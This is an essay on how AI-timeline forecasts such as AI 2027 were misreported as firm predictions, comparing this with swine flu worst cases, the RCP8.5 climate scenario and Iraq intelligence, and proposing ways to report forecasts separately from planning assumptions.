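At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model that gave later dates. In January the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI doom. The Irish Examiner reprinted the article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It said that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and had set 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a revised "doom timeline", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" in its subheading.

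Later that month, the AI Futures Project listed three mistakes in this coverage.

It complained that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. The clearest case is Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. AI kills almost everyone in only one ending, and that happens in 2030.

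The complaint is less fair to the Guardian. The version in the Irish Examiner describes 2027 as a "most likely" guess and mentions that some authors had longer timelines. It also quotes Kokotajlo saying their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. Someone who read only the headline would have missed this.

Several newspapers compared the old modal year with a different statistic, the date the new model produced when all its inputs were set to their medians. The Independent correctly called 2027 the most likely year, then presented 2034 as a revision of it. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was an easy mistake to make, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or new modal year very prominently.

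The model's website opened with a forecast based on Lifland's inputs. Journalists attributed it to Kokotajlo, who was better known, although the inputs were labeled as Lifland's on the page. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

The published forecasts for AGI show how much these mix-ups can matter. Kokotajlo's modal year in April 2025 was 2027, and Lifland's median in January 2026 was the start of 2035. Anyone who compared the two would see a delay of about seven and a half years, taking "2027" to mean the middle of that year. But one year of that is the gap between Kokotajlo's mode and his median, and three more are the gap between his median and Lifland's earlier one. Only the remaining three and a half years come from Lifland changing his forecast.

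Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years. In an AXRP interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland said Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved by only one or two years, to 2028 or 2029. Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that Kokotajlo had ruled that out.

The group wrote to each publication to point out the mistakes. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any.

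### Did the title invite the mistake?

Lifland thinks the title was one reason people focused on the date more than the team had expected. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast. He still thinks the attention did good overall, because many people came to see that AI might arrive soon, which was roughly the team's message.

A harsher critic, whom the team had interviewed early in the project, thought the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, and that people who had been more careful would bear part of the loss. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed it if the critic had objected before the launch. In a team survey, his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 piece "What 2026 looks like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and then "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought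 only the last of these would have been better than the title they used.

Another critic thought that more disclaimers wouldn't have helped. The authors had admitted their uncertainty in several places, but they had also published long research supplements with statistics and graphs, which readers associate with well-supported conclusions. Lifland agreed that the forecasts relied on a lot of guesswork and that the summaries should have made this clearer. He still thought the guesses deserved some weight, because few people had spent as long on the question.

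One graph supports the critics. It showed the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and new models seemed to land right on the predicted line. But the line came from a simplified formula, not from the group's forecasting model. One author said he had meant to draw a proper one but ran out of time. He said the new models would have been slightly above the correct line, so AI was progressing a little faster than the forecast. The mistake made the forecast look more precise, but it didn't make early AI look more likely than it was.

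The main defence of the title, made by one commenter on LessWrong, is that a duller one would have drawn less attention. That is plausible, but the year wasn't the only thing that drew readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the whole text to make it more engaging, and Lifland thinks this probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. The same story might have done nearly as well under Kokotajlo's third choice of title.

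The exact year in the title could matter, though another defender thought it hardly would. The defender argued that nobody will hold the title against the authors if AI is clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved them if AI still looks like an ordinary technology. But AI could also be advancing very quickly at the end of 2027 and still be two years from what the story describes. A title with 2029 in it would then have served them better, and it would also have been closer to their medians.

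### Why the earliest dates spread furthest

A few months after *AI 2027* appeared, a LessWrong user wrote that most people they knew with fairly short AI timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period. Another user replied that they hadn't known this, and that almost everything they heard was about AGI arriving within a few years. The first user agreed that coverage leaned towards very short timelines, but thought this made some sense because the scenarios where AI arrives very soon are the ones that call for action now.

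This applies the leverage argument to publicity. But the same commenter expected many people to come away thinking that experts had confidently predicted an early date, and to hold it against the experts later. The commenter wanted someone to write equally vivid scenarios with longer timelines.

A third user objected that early dates spread because they are surprising, not because anyone has weighed their leverage, so the extra attention they get is unlikely to match what they deserve. This user advised people to correct for the excess before deciding how much extra attention early scenarios should get.

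With a leverage of three, our researcher gives 56% of her effort to the early scenario, which she considers 30% likely. Her leverage would have to be 21 to justify giving that scenario 90% of news coverage. Members of the public can't correct for leverage, because they don't know anyone's leverage and may not realise that it affected what they read, so nine articles about 2027 and one about 2040 look to them like nine experts against one.

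Publicity may also lead people to treat a possible catastrophe as certain. One commenter doubted that most people can make sense of a 10% chance of catastrophe, and thought they round it down to "it won't happen" or up to "it will". If so, a campaign to raise people's estimates from 1% to 10% may cause some of them to go from ignoring the danger to expecting it. This is one person's impression, but it fits the experiments in which people remembered an unlikely claim better than the word "unlikely".

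### What a missed date costs

One critic of *AI 2027* worried that people might notice in 2028 that nothing in the story had happened, and would then dismiss AI safety as they had dismissed the 2012 apocalypse by 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer or set the story later.

A sensible warning system can be wrong most of the time. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so a warning means roughly a 25% chance of a tornado, close to our researcher's 30%. Forecasters still issue them because spending an hour in the basement for nothing is much less bad than being caught in the open. If being caught is 100 times as bad, people should shelter whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1%.

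People may stop responding to warnings after repeated false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. This evidence is worrying because it concerns actual deaths and injuries, not what people say they would do. But the study compared places, so it can't show directly that people had stopped listening, and the places may have differed in ways that the analysis missed.

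Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say that they took shelter. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take protective action. What people report in a survey may differ from what they do during a real warning, so these results don't negate the other study's findings on deaths.

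The reassuring result probably applies less well to *AI 2027*. The people surveyed apparently didn't keep track of false alarms, and someone who has heard dozens of warnings may easily forget which ones came to nothing, but everyone will notice when 2027 ends. Responding to a tornado warning also takes an hour, while a warning about AI may lead people to change careers or governments to pass laws. People are likely to resent a false alarm more if they gave up more because of it.

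On the other hand, a tornado either arrives or doesn't, while AI can fall short of a scenario and still alarm people. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2028 but AI has taken over much of someone's job, that person may decide that the authors got the date wrong but were right about where AI was heading. People who thought the authors had promised a specific year are the most likely to feel cheated.

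Stating the probability might prevent some of this. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly fewer false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and decide better. Players in a game read every number in front of them, though, which newspaper readers may not do.

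### What an unheard warning costs

Ord has argued that forecasters shouldn't stay silent until they are nearly certain, even though doing so could avoid false alarms. Scientists usually wait for strong evidence before they announce a result, but he thinks that is the wrong rule when the stakes are this high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. If our researcher says nothing because she gives early automation only a 30% chance, and she is right about the odds, there is a 30% chance it will arrive without her having warned anyone.

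A warning also has to be memorable. Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out advanced AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is accurate and short, but the person he was talking to thought it would work better on policymakers than on his friends, and a million people probably wouldn't visit a website to read it.

Whether the extra attention is worth the risk depends on how many people stop listening afterwards. Suppose a report with a date in its title persuades 100 officials to prepare, while a more cautious report persuades 50. The authors give the date a 30% chance of being right, and if it passes quietly, 40 of the 100 officials will ignore them from then on. On average, 72 officials will still be listening (a 30% chance of 100 and a 70% chance of 60), so the dated report does better than the cautious one even though its date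 will probably be wrong.

But a missed date can also damage other researchers' credibility. Suppose it leads 40 officials to stop listening to researchers who never named a year. The date is missed seven times out of ten, so the average loss is 28 listeners. That brings the total down to 44, which is worse than the cautious report's total. This was the critic's point about more careful people suffering for the title. The numbers are invented, but they show why authors who count only their own audience will tend to choose the bolder date.

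Simmons and Sutter found a similar balance for tornadoes. Earlier warnings save lives, but false alarms lead to more deaths, and the two effects were about the same size. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. It would have to improve the forecasts themselves.

### Back to 2027

The reported delay didn't last. Three months after releasing the model behind the January headlines, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again and reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount that the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*,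 an article for the defence news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Someone who read only the headlines would have seen 2027, then 2034, then 2027 again, and might reasonably conclude that the forecasters were guessing. The forecasters' median estimates had also moved in both directions, but by much less. No one had postponed the danger by seven years, so people who relaxed in January because they thought an expert had done so were mistaken.

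The headline of the November update said that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Below it, the authors explained that this was likely but not certain, and that they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Those qualifications could get lost as easily as the first footnote did.

If the explosion comes in 2027, many people will remember *AI 2027* as a correct prediction, even though its authors thought when they published it that AGI would probably take longer. If it doesn't come, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, critics will have a better case than they had in January, because this time the authors did say that 2027 was more likely than not.

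## Have planning scenarios turned into beliefs in other fields?

In at least three other fields, people have come to treat a planning scenario as a forecast, though usually not the experts who chose it. Newspaper readers in 2009 took a British planning figure for swine flu deaths as a prediction. Researchers who study the effects of climate change often described a high-emissions scenario as the path the world was already on. The closest match to belief drift is British intelligence on Iraq, where analysts kept reporting the same danger for more than a decade on little new evidence.

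### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

Before 2009, the British government's upper planning assumption for a flu pandemic was 750,000 deaths, roughly what would happen if half the population fell ill and 2.5% of them died. The swine flu virus that reached Britain in April 2009 was far milder than the one the government had planned for. At the end of June, its scientific advisers urgently asked their modellers for new planning figures.

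Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer for England, presented the results to reporters on 16 July, when about 30 people in Britain had died. That evening Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, set them out for BBC readers:

| Share of the population who fall ill | Deaths if 0.1% of them die | Deaths if 0.35% of them die |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 22,000 |
| 30% | 19,000 | 65,000 |

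Walsh told readers that these weren't predictions and that headline writers would be sure to pick the biggest number. *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* (Laurance, 2009) appeared in the Independent the next day. The headline was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the NHS expected those deaths. Even a blog post from the BMJ, a medical journal, referred to the government's "worst case scenario predictions".

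In her review of the government's response, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), Dame Deirdre Hine wrote that Donaldson took great care to explain that the figures were for planning, and that a number of journalists reported them responsibly. People still got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Hine partly blamed the official term for the figure, "reasonable worst case", which makes an outcome sound fairly likely.

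The term was misleading because the planners had combined a reasonable worst case for how many people would fall ill with a reasonable worst case for how many of them would die. As with the builder's budget, the combination is much less likely than either part. For example, if each part independently had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of both would be one in a hundred.

Once the first wave had given them enough data, the modellers forecast the second wave very accurately. But officials were still concentrating on the planning assumptions, and nobody used the forecasts publicly, so the public heard what the NHS was preparing for but not what the modellers expected.

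In September the government cut the worst-case death rate to 0.1% of those who fell ill, according to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers. It still assumed that 30% of people would fall ill, so by Walsh's table the worst case was now about 19,000 deaths. By the following March the virus had killed 457 people. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* then described the warnings of 65,000 deaths as "far too pessimistic". That judges the figure as a forecast, but a worst case isn't wrong just because fewer people die.

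There is some evidence that planning affected the experts too. Hine found that journalists, officials and emergency planners had all been waiting for a severe pandemic, because they had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu. Many supposed that swine flu would be "the big one", and she thought this had influenced much of their thinking. But she didn't measure what anyone believed before or after, and bird flu was a real reason to worry.

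We also can't infer what ministers believed from what they bought. They ordered enough vaccine for the whole population, and told Hine that this was the only choice they felt comfortable with while they knew so little about the virus. She didn't criticise them, because she accepted that the vaccine was a kind of insurance, which people usually buy without expecting to need it.

Hine recommended that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response in proportion to the risk. They could plan for the worst, or for the most likely outcome and change course if necessary. She also wanted the government to reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case", to review how it calculated planning scenarios and used them in public, and to publish its scientists' forecasts regularly. If new figures came out every week or two, each would get less attention in the news.

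A committee of MPs agreed with much of this in 2011. They accepted that the worst case had been useful to the NHS but said it had led to sensationalised coverage, PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* reported. In the UK Parliament's *Scientific evidence report published* (2011), the MP Andrew Miller said the public should become familiar with the "most probable scenarios" as well.

A later planning document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, still gives 750,000 deaths as the "reasonable worst case", though the same sentence states that such a high number is relatively unlikely.

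### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit this century, so climate modellers run their models on a handful of scenarios. RCP8.5 was the highest of the four in the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario's designers wanted to explore a high outcome, and its emissions were based on a dramatic expansion in coal use.

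A sizeable portion of the research on future climate impacts went on to use the RCP8.5 scenario, according to *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019). People often called it "business as usual", which suggested that it was likely unless society made a serious effort to cut emissions.

Researchers had a good reason to use RCP8.5 regardless of how likely it was. Climate models take a lot of computing time to run, and the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural ups and downs in the weather. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which describes the newest set of scenarios, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) expect modellers to need more runs to tell the low-emissions scenarios apart. A researcher who can do only a few runs may therefore learn most from a high-emissions scenario. Our AI researcher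 chooses an early date for much the same reason, since her effort achieves more in that scenario.

The phrase "business as usual" made this choice easy to misread. It can mean a world in which governments adopt no new climate policies. RCP8.5 was one possible version of that world, with especially high emissions. The phrase can also mean what will happen if things go on as they are. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper on coral reefs, used it in the first sense, for a future without efforts to reduce emissions.

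A 2021 paper on South Korea, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, came closer to the second. It described RCP8.5 as the result "if the current carbon dioxide emissions continue", and compared it with a lower scenario to predict the benefits of climate policy. But emissions in RCP8.5 rise over the century. Even the highest of the new scenarios, which is lower than RCP8.5's successor, has emissions in 2100 about a third above today's. If researchers start from a baseline that is too high, they will overestimate how much damage a policy prevents.

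In *Nature* in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that people should stop presenting it as the likely result of business as usual. Hausfather had argued a month earlier that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, not the 3–5°C usually cited.

Some climate scientists were unimpressed by the correction. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions had relied on Hausfather's earlier piece. His worry about how people will use a correction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the original label accurate. In *BAU wow wow* (Gavin, 2020), on the blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt wrote that he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested,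 but didn't consider this a very substantive change.

That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) published the main defence of the scenario itself, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They pointed out that the scenario's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total. They also thought it was a good match for current policies up to mid-century, and concluded that if RCP8.5 didn't exist, "we'd have to create it".

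Their argument is stronger for the next few decades than for 2100. The scenarios all began from similar emissions in 2005, and their totals had only 15 years to separate by 2020, so a close match in that year is weak evidence of how much coal people will burn in 2090. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) compared the scenarios with a set of probabilistic projections. In those projections, emissions in 2100 had well under a 1% chance of exceeding those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. That probability depends on the judgments built into the projections, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for SSP5-8.5 to count as likely.

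In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues left SSP5-8.5 out of the new set of scenarios. They wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. By their account, some of the change came from evidence. Someone who thought RCP8.5 fairly likely when it was new may therefore have been less mistaken than someone who repeated the claim ten years later.

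The new set also makes the old confusion less likely. Its "High" scenario has emissions as high as the designers find plausible, and assumes that governments abandon some of their current climate policies. A separate "Medium" scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, so anyone who wants to know where current policies lead no longer needs to use the highest one.

The designers declined to give the new scenarios probabilities because the necessary judgments aren't widely shared among researchers. They say only that each scenario has a non-negligible chance, and that they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. Their choice is understandable, but a town planning its flood defences still can't tell whether "High" means a 2% chance or a 20% chance.

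Public reaction to the change resembled the headlines about *AI 2027*'s supposed delay. President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster's *On the death of RCP8.5*. The designers had retired a scenario rather than withdrawn a forecast. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, according to the *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the research programme behind the scenarios.

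The correction was also slow, with more than six years between the *Nature* article and the new set of scenarios. Some delay is built into the research. For the previous set, modellers needed from 2015 to 2020 to get from emissions data to finished climate runs, and people studying the effects on crops or cities had to wait for those runs. So a biologist who uses a standard scenario may be relying on assumptions that its designers already doubt.

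It is harder to say whether researchers' beliefs changed. A biologist can copy "business as usual" from an earlier paper without considering how likely the scenario is. The papers are good evidence that the scenario's label changed, but nobody seems to have asked the researchers how likely they thought the scenario was before and after they began using that label.

### Plague in Iraq

Intelligence analysts record how likely they think things are, usually in words. The British government set up an inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq failed to turn up the weapons the government had warned about. The inquiry's report, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), is usually called the Butler Review.

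One of its smaller findings is the most relevant to drift. According to extracts printed in The Independent, Butler's committee thought the government was right to take precautions around the time of the 1991 Gulf War in case Iraq had weapons containing plague or "dusty mustard", a powdered form of mustard gas.

The committee was puzzled by how the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which judges intelligence for the British government, then treated the two agents. Dusty mustard disappeared from the JIC's assessments from 1993, while plague stayed in them until March 2003. The JIC received little new intelligence about plague, most of it old or unconvincing, yet its judgment changed back and forth between "possibly" and "probably".

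The JIC used "probably", a claim about likelihood, in confidential assessments rather than in a speech meant to persuade the public. The danger had first deserved attention because ignoring it would have been so harmful. By 2003 the analysts were sometimes calling it likely, though their evidence had hardly improved. This is what a drift from planning to belief would look like from outside, although we can't tell what each analyst privately believed.

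In a passage quoted by the Global Policy Forum, the committee described a wider pattern in which analysts tended to overreact to their previous errors. This created a risk of worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats, becoming the 'prevailing wisdom'". For example, one analyst might write that she can't rule out hidden stocks of a weapon, a second might cite her report as a reason to suspect them, and a third, who has read both, might treat the stocks as established.

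But the analysts also had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and had spent years trying to deceive international inspectors. Britain had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes, so most reports relied on inference. Given this, a careful analyst might well have thought Iraq was hiding something.

The committee criticized the analysts for giving too little attention to other explanations and for judging Iraq's own declarations by a different standard of proof. Koehler's review found that people who assume a claim is true in order to explain it tend to make similar mistakes. But the committee blamed old evidence, unreliable sources and suspicion of Iraq, and didn't say that planning for plague made anyone believe in it. So even this case, the best of the three, doesn't show that planning for a scenario can cause belief in it, as the drift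 hypothesis claims.

More caveats were lost when the intelligence was presented to the public. In September 2002, the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Butler Review called it a serious weakness that the dossier hadn't made the JIC's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clear enough, Disarmament Diplomacy reports. Tony Blair, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Butler's committee thought this description may have strengthened readers' impression that the evidence was firmer than it was, according to PBS (2004).

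The belief was finally corrected by the invasion, because more than a year later nobody had found the weapons. The government then promised Parliament that in any future publication it would keep the JIC's assessments separate from its own case and include the JIC's caveats (Hansard (2004)). That would help the public, but it wouldn't stop analysts from losing track of the caveats.

### Which case is most like AI forecasting?

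The swine flu case is the closest match so far for the forecasters who publish their numbers. Readers who took the date in *AI 2027* as a prediction made the same mistake as people who thought the government expected 65,000 deaths. In both cases, the public heard a view that the people who produced the number didn't hold. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts later when the evidence seemed to call for it, whereas the JIC kept plague in its assessments for a decade with little evidence either way.

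RCP8.5 is a better guide to the rest of the field. Most people who used it hadn't designed it, just as most people who work on AI safety haven't built a forecasting model. An AI safety researcher who writes "given short timelines" at the top of a grant application may be like the biologist who wrote "business as usual". She has taken a phrase from specialists that is useful for her work, but she may never have asked how likely they think that scenario is. If her own belief then changes, the specialists' published forecasts won't show it.

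The plague case is the one to worry about when evidence is scarce or secret, as it is for questions like how governments would react to automated AI research or what AI companies know but haven't disclosed. People could hold an assumption about those questions for years without anything forcing them to reconsider it.

None of the three is a perfect match, because our researcher's scenario isn't a worst case. She gives it a 30% chance. Mistaking a one-in-a-hundred scenario for a forecast is a bigger error than sliding from 30% to 56%, but the bigger error is easier to catch. By the end of the swine flu pandemic, anyone could see that 457 deaths was far below 65,000. If companies haven't automated AI research by 2029, someone who gave it a 30% chance won't be surprised, and someone who gave it 56% will be only mildly surprised.

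### How often does this happen?

We can't estimate from these cases how often planning scenarios turn into beliefs, since we know about them only because something went wrong. Governments don't usually commission an inquiry into an assumption that everyone understood was only for planning. We might find three well-known failures whether one planning scenario in five turned into a belief or one in ten thousand did.

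The same records contain cases where a planning scenario apparently didn't turn into a belief. Dusty mustard and plague both began as precautions, but analysts in the same organisation stopped mentioning dusty mustard within a few years. Britain's flu planners kept their figure of 750,000 deaths through a pandemic that killed 457 people, and still described a toll that high as relatively unlikely. These examples aren't a fair sample either, since they come from documents that somebody examined because of a related failure.

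To estimate how often planning scenarios turn into beliefs, researchers would have to choose the scenarios before knowing how they turned out. A government's list of national risks would be a good place to start, because it covers risks as different as floods and power cuts. When officials take responsibility for a risk, researchers could ask them how likely they think it is, and ask again two years later. The researchers could compare any change in these estimates with the change among officials who had seen the same evidence but were planning for something else.

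## How can forecasters report what they believe apart from what they plan for?

To keep belief separate from planning, forecasters can state the probability of a scenario in one sentence and use another to explain which scenario they are planning for and why.

Suppose that in January 2026 our researcher tells a meeting, "We have three years." She might mean that companies will probably automate AI research by the end of 2028, that 2028 is the most likely year, that she can't rule it out, or that the team has agreed to plan on it. Her colleagues will each pick a meaning, and in a few months she may forget which one she meant.

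A full report would settle this. The numbers below are invented.

| What she states | Her answer | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI company can do all its AI research without human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down | Comparing forecasts of different events |
| Date of the forecast | January 2026 | Quoting it after she has changed her mind |
| All-things-considered forecast | 10% by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032, 90% by the end of 2060 | Hearing a single year as a promise |
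| Independent impression | 20% by the end of 2028 | Treating borrowed opinions as new evidence |
| Whom she deferred to | Two forecasters who use the same model, so she counted them as one | Counting one source twice |
| What she plans for, and why | 56% of her effort goes to arrival by the end of 2028, because she thinks her work would count three times as much then | Taking the 56% for a forecast |

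In conversation, she can shorten this to "I think there's a 30% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028, and I'm mostly planning for that case because my work would matter most in it."

Nobody seems to have tested whether reporting forecasts this way prevents belief drift. If a forecaster has already come to believe 56%, she will write 56% on the forecast line, and that report alone won't show the drift. But last year's report will have 30% on the same line for the same milestone, and she will have to explain the difference.

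### Saying whose view it is

Clarke offered three sample sentences for people who haven't worked out their own timelines. In the first, the speaker has thought for half an hour, put her own numbers into Cotra's forecasting framework and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know the report well enough to say whether she accepts its assumptions. In the second, she defers to Cotra, who seems to have thought about the question the most. In the third, she says, "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to."

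Any of these is more useful than a median alone. Someone who hears that the speaker defers to Cotra can look up Cotra's forecast and count it only once. Clarke also thought people who have to describe how they defer are more likely to notice when their method makes no sense.

An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments. Clarke explained to a commenter that an argument you hear and find convincing becomes part of your own view. You defer when you change your estimate because of what someone else believes, without engaging with their reasons. Our researcher's 20% can therefore include everything she has learned from her colleagues' arguments, and only the step from 20% to 30% is deference.

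The two estimates are hard to keep separate for long. One commenter warned that they "bleed into each other over time", and that someone who drops her own model to adopt an expert's number may end up with no model at all. It would help if forecasters wrote down their own impression before looking up anyone else's forecast. People may also be reluctant to say whom they rely on. Another commenter, who had spent a year trying to find out, reported that people didn't answer even when asked.

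### A model's output and its author's forecast

The AI Futures Project has published perhaps the most detailed example of this kind of reporting. In January 2026, after newspapers had confused several of its figures, it put them in a table with separate columns for the modal year, the median, and the date the group's model gives when every input is at its median. Separate rows show the authors' all-things-considered forecasts, the results of two versions of the April 2025 model, and those of the December 2025 model.

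A model run on the median value of each input can give a date far from the median date. Suppose automating AI research takes two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a model with median inputs gives four years in total. But if the stages are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the median total is seven years. The true median is later because there are two chances of a long delay.

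Forecasters also don't always agree with their own models. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said Brendan Halstead's version of its model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and put his own forecast at 60% and 80%, so reporting only the model's output would have overstated his confidence.

But a model's output isn't necessarily an independent impression. Kokotajlo chose one of his inputs partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so their opinions affected the result before he made any adjustments. Because he disclosed this, readers who combine the three men's forecasts know that they aren't fully independent.

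The forecasts are easier to compare now that they all leave out any slowdown imposed by governments, but a minister who wants to know what will happen still has to allow for one.

The group has added the caveat about 2027, changed the model's default inputs, and made its newer forecasts easier to find. The foreword to *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues now links to their latest forecast, and the January post opens with a note pointing readers to the April forecasts. These changes cover most of the template, but the table has no line for what each author is planning for. That is reasonable in a record of forecasts, but someone whose work depends on a scenario should add that line.

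### Giving a range instead of a year

Ord would rather forecasters didn't sum up their timelines in a single year. In *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, he argues that most people should spread their forecasts widely because well-informed experts still disagree. Anyone who names a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it is wrong. The experts' own forecasts are wide as well. Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if it has the wrong goals and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 3 years away to 100.

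Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show what a single number leaves out. Its median was four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean between three and five, although the forecast stretched past 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms.

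Ord imagines a policymaker summing this up as "no idea when it will happen", with anything from next year to six presidential terms away possible. He admits that this undersells the forecast, but thinks it is a pretty good summary of both Kokotajlo's view and his own. The summary's weakness is that it fits both views even though their medians were eight years apart (for slightly different milestones). Someone deciding whether to act during this presidential term needs to know about that difference, which the percentages for each term would show.

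A range should also narrow when the evidence supports a narrower one. Ord published his essay in March 2026, and by November Lifland and colleagues were giving a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If that is what they believe, a vaguer statement would describe their belief less accurately, even if it sounded more modest.

One reader objected that Ord's milestones were too vague, since people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over from humanity. Ord replied that with a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, forecasters get stuck on how hard the last 1% will be, which hardly matters for their plans. He is probably right about choosing a career. But a vague milestone makes drift harder to detect, because our researcher could say 30% for years while her idea of "automated"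 gradually became easier to satisfy.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may worry that giving ranges will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in ordinary statistics, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

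| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a statement that it was uncertain | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, adding a range to a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and made almost no difference to trust in its source. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, which used a live article on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no clear effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians. Forecasters would probably do better to give a range of dates than to write "it could happen sooner or later than this".

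These were facts about the present and past, though, and people may react differently to forecasts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both facts and forecasts with 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read that Covid was expected to kill about 591 people a day in the coming week, and some of those people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Ranges again made no clear difference to trust in the numbers or in the people who produced them.

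But the range didn't make the forecast seem clearly more uncertain either, so people may have kept trusting it because they barely noticed the range. In the 2020 experiments, people noticed ranges but not how wide they were. They thought an unemployment figure was about equally uncertain whether its range was half or double the original width. That is a problem for Ord's approach, which relies on listeners understanding that the range is very wide.

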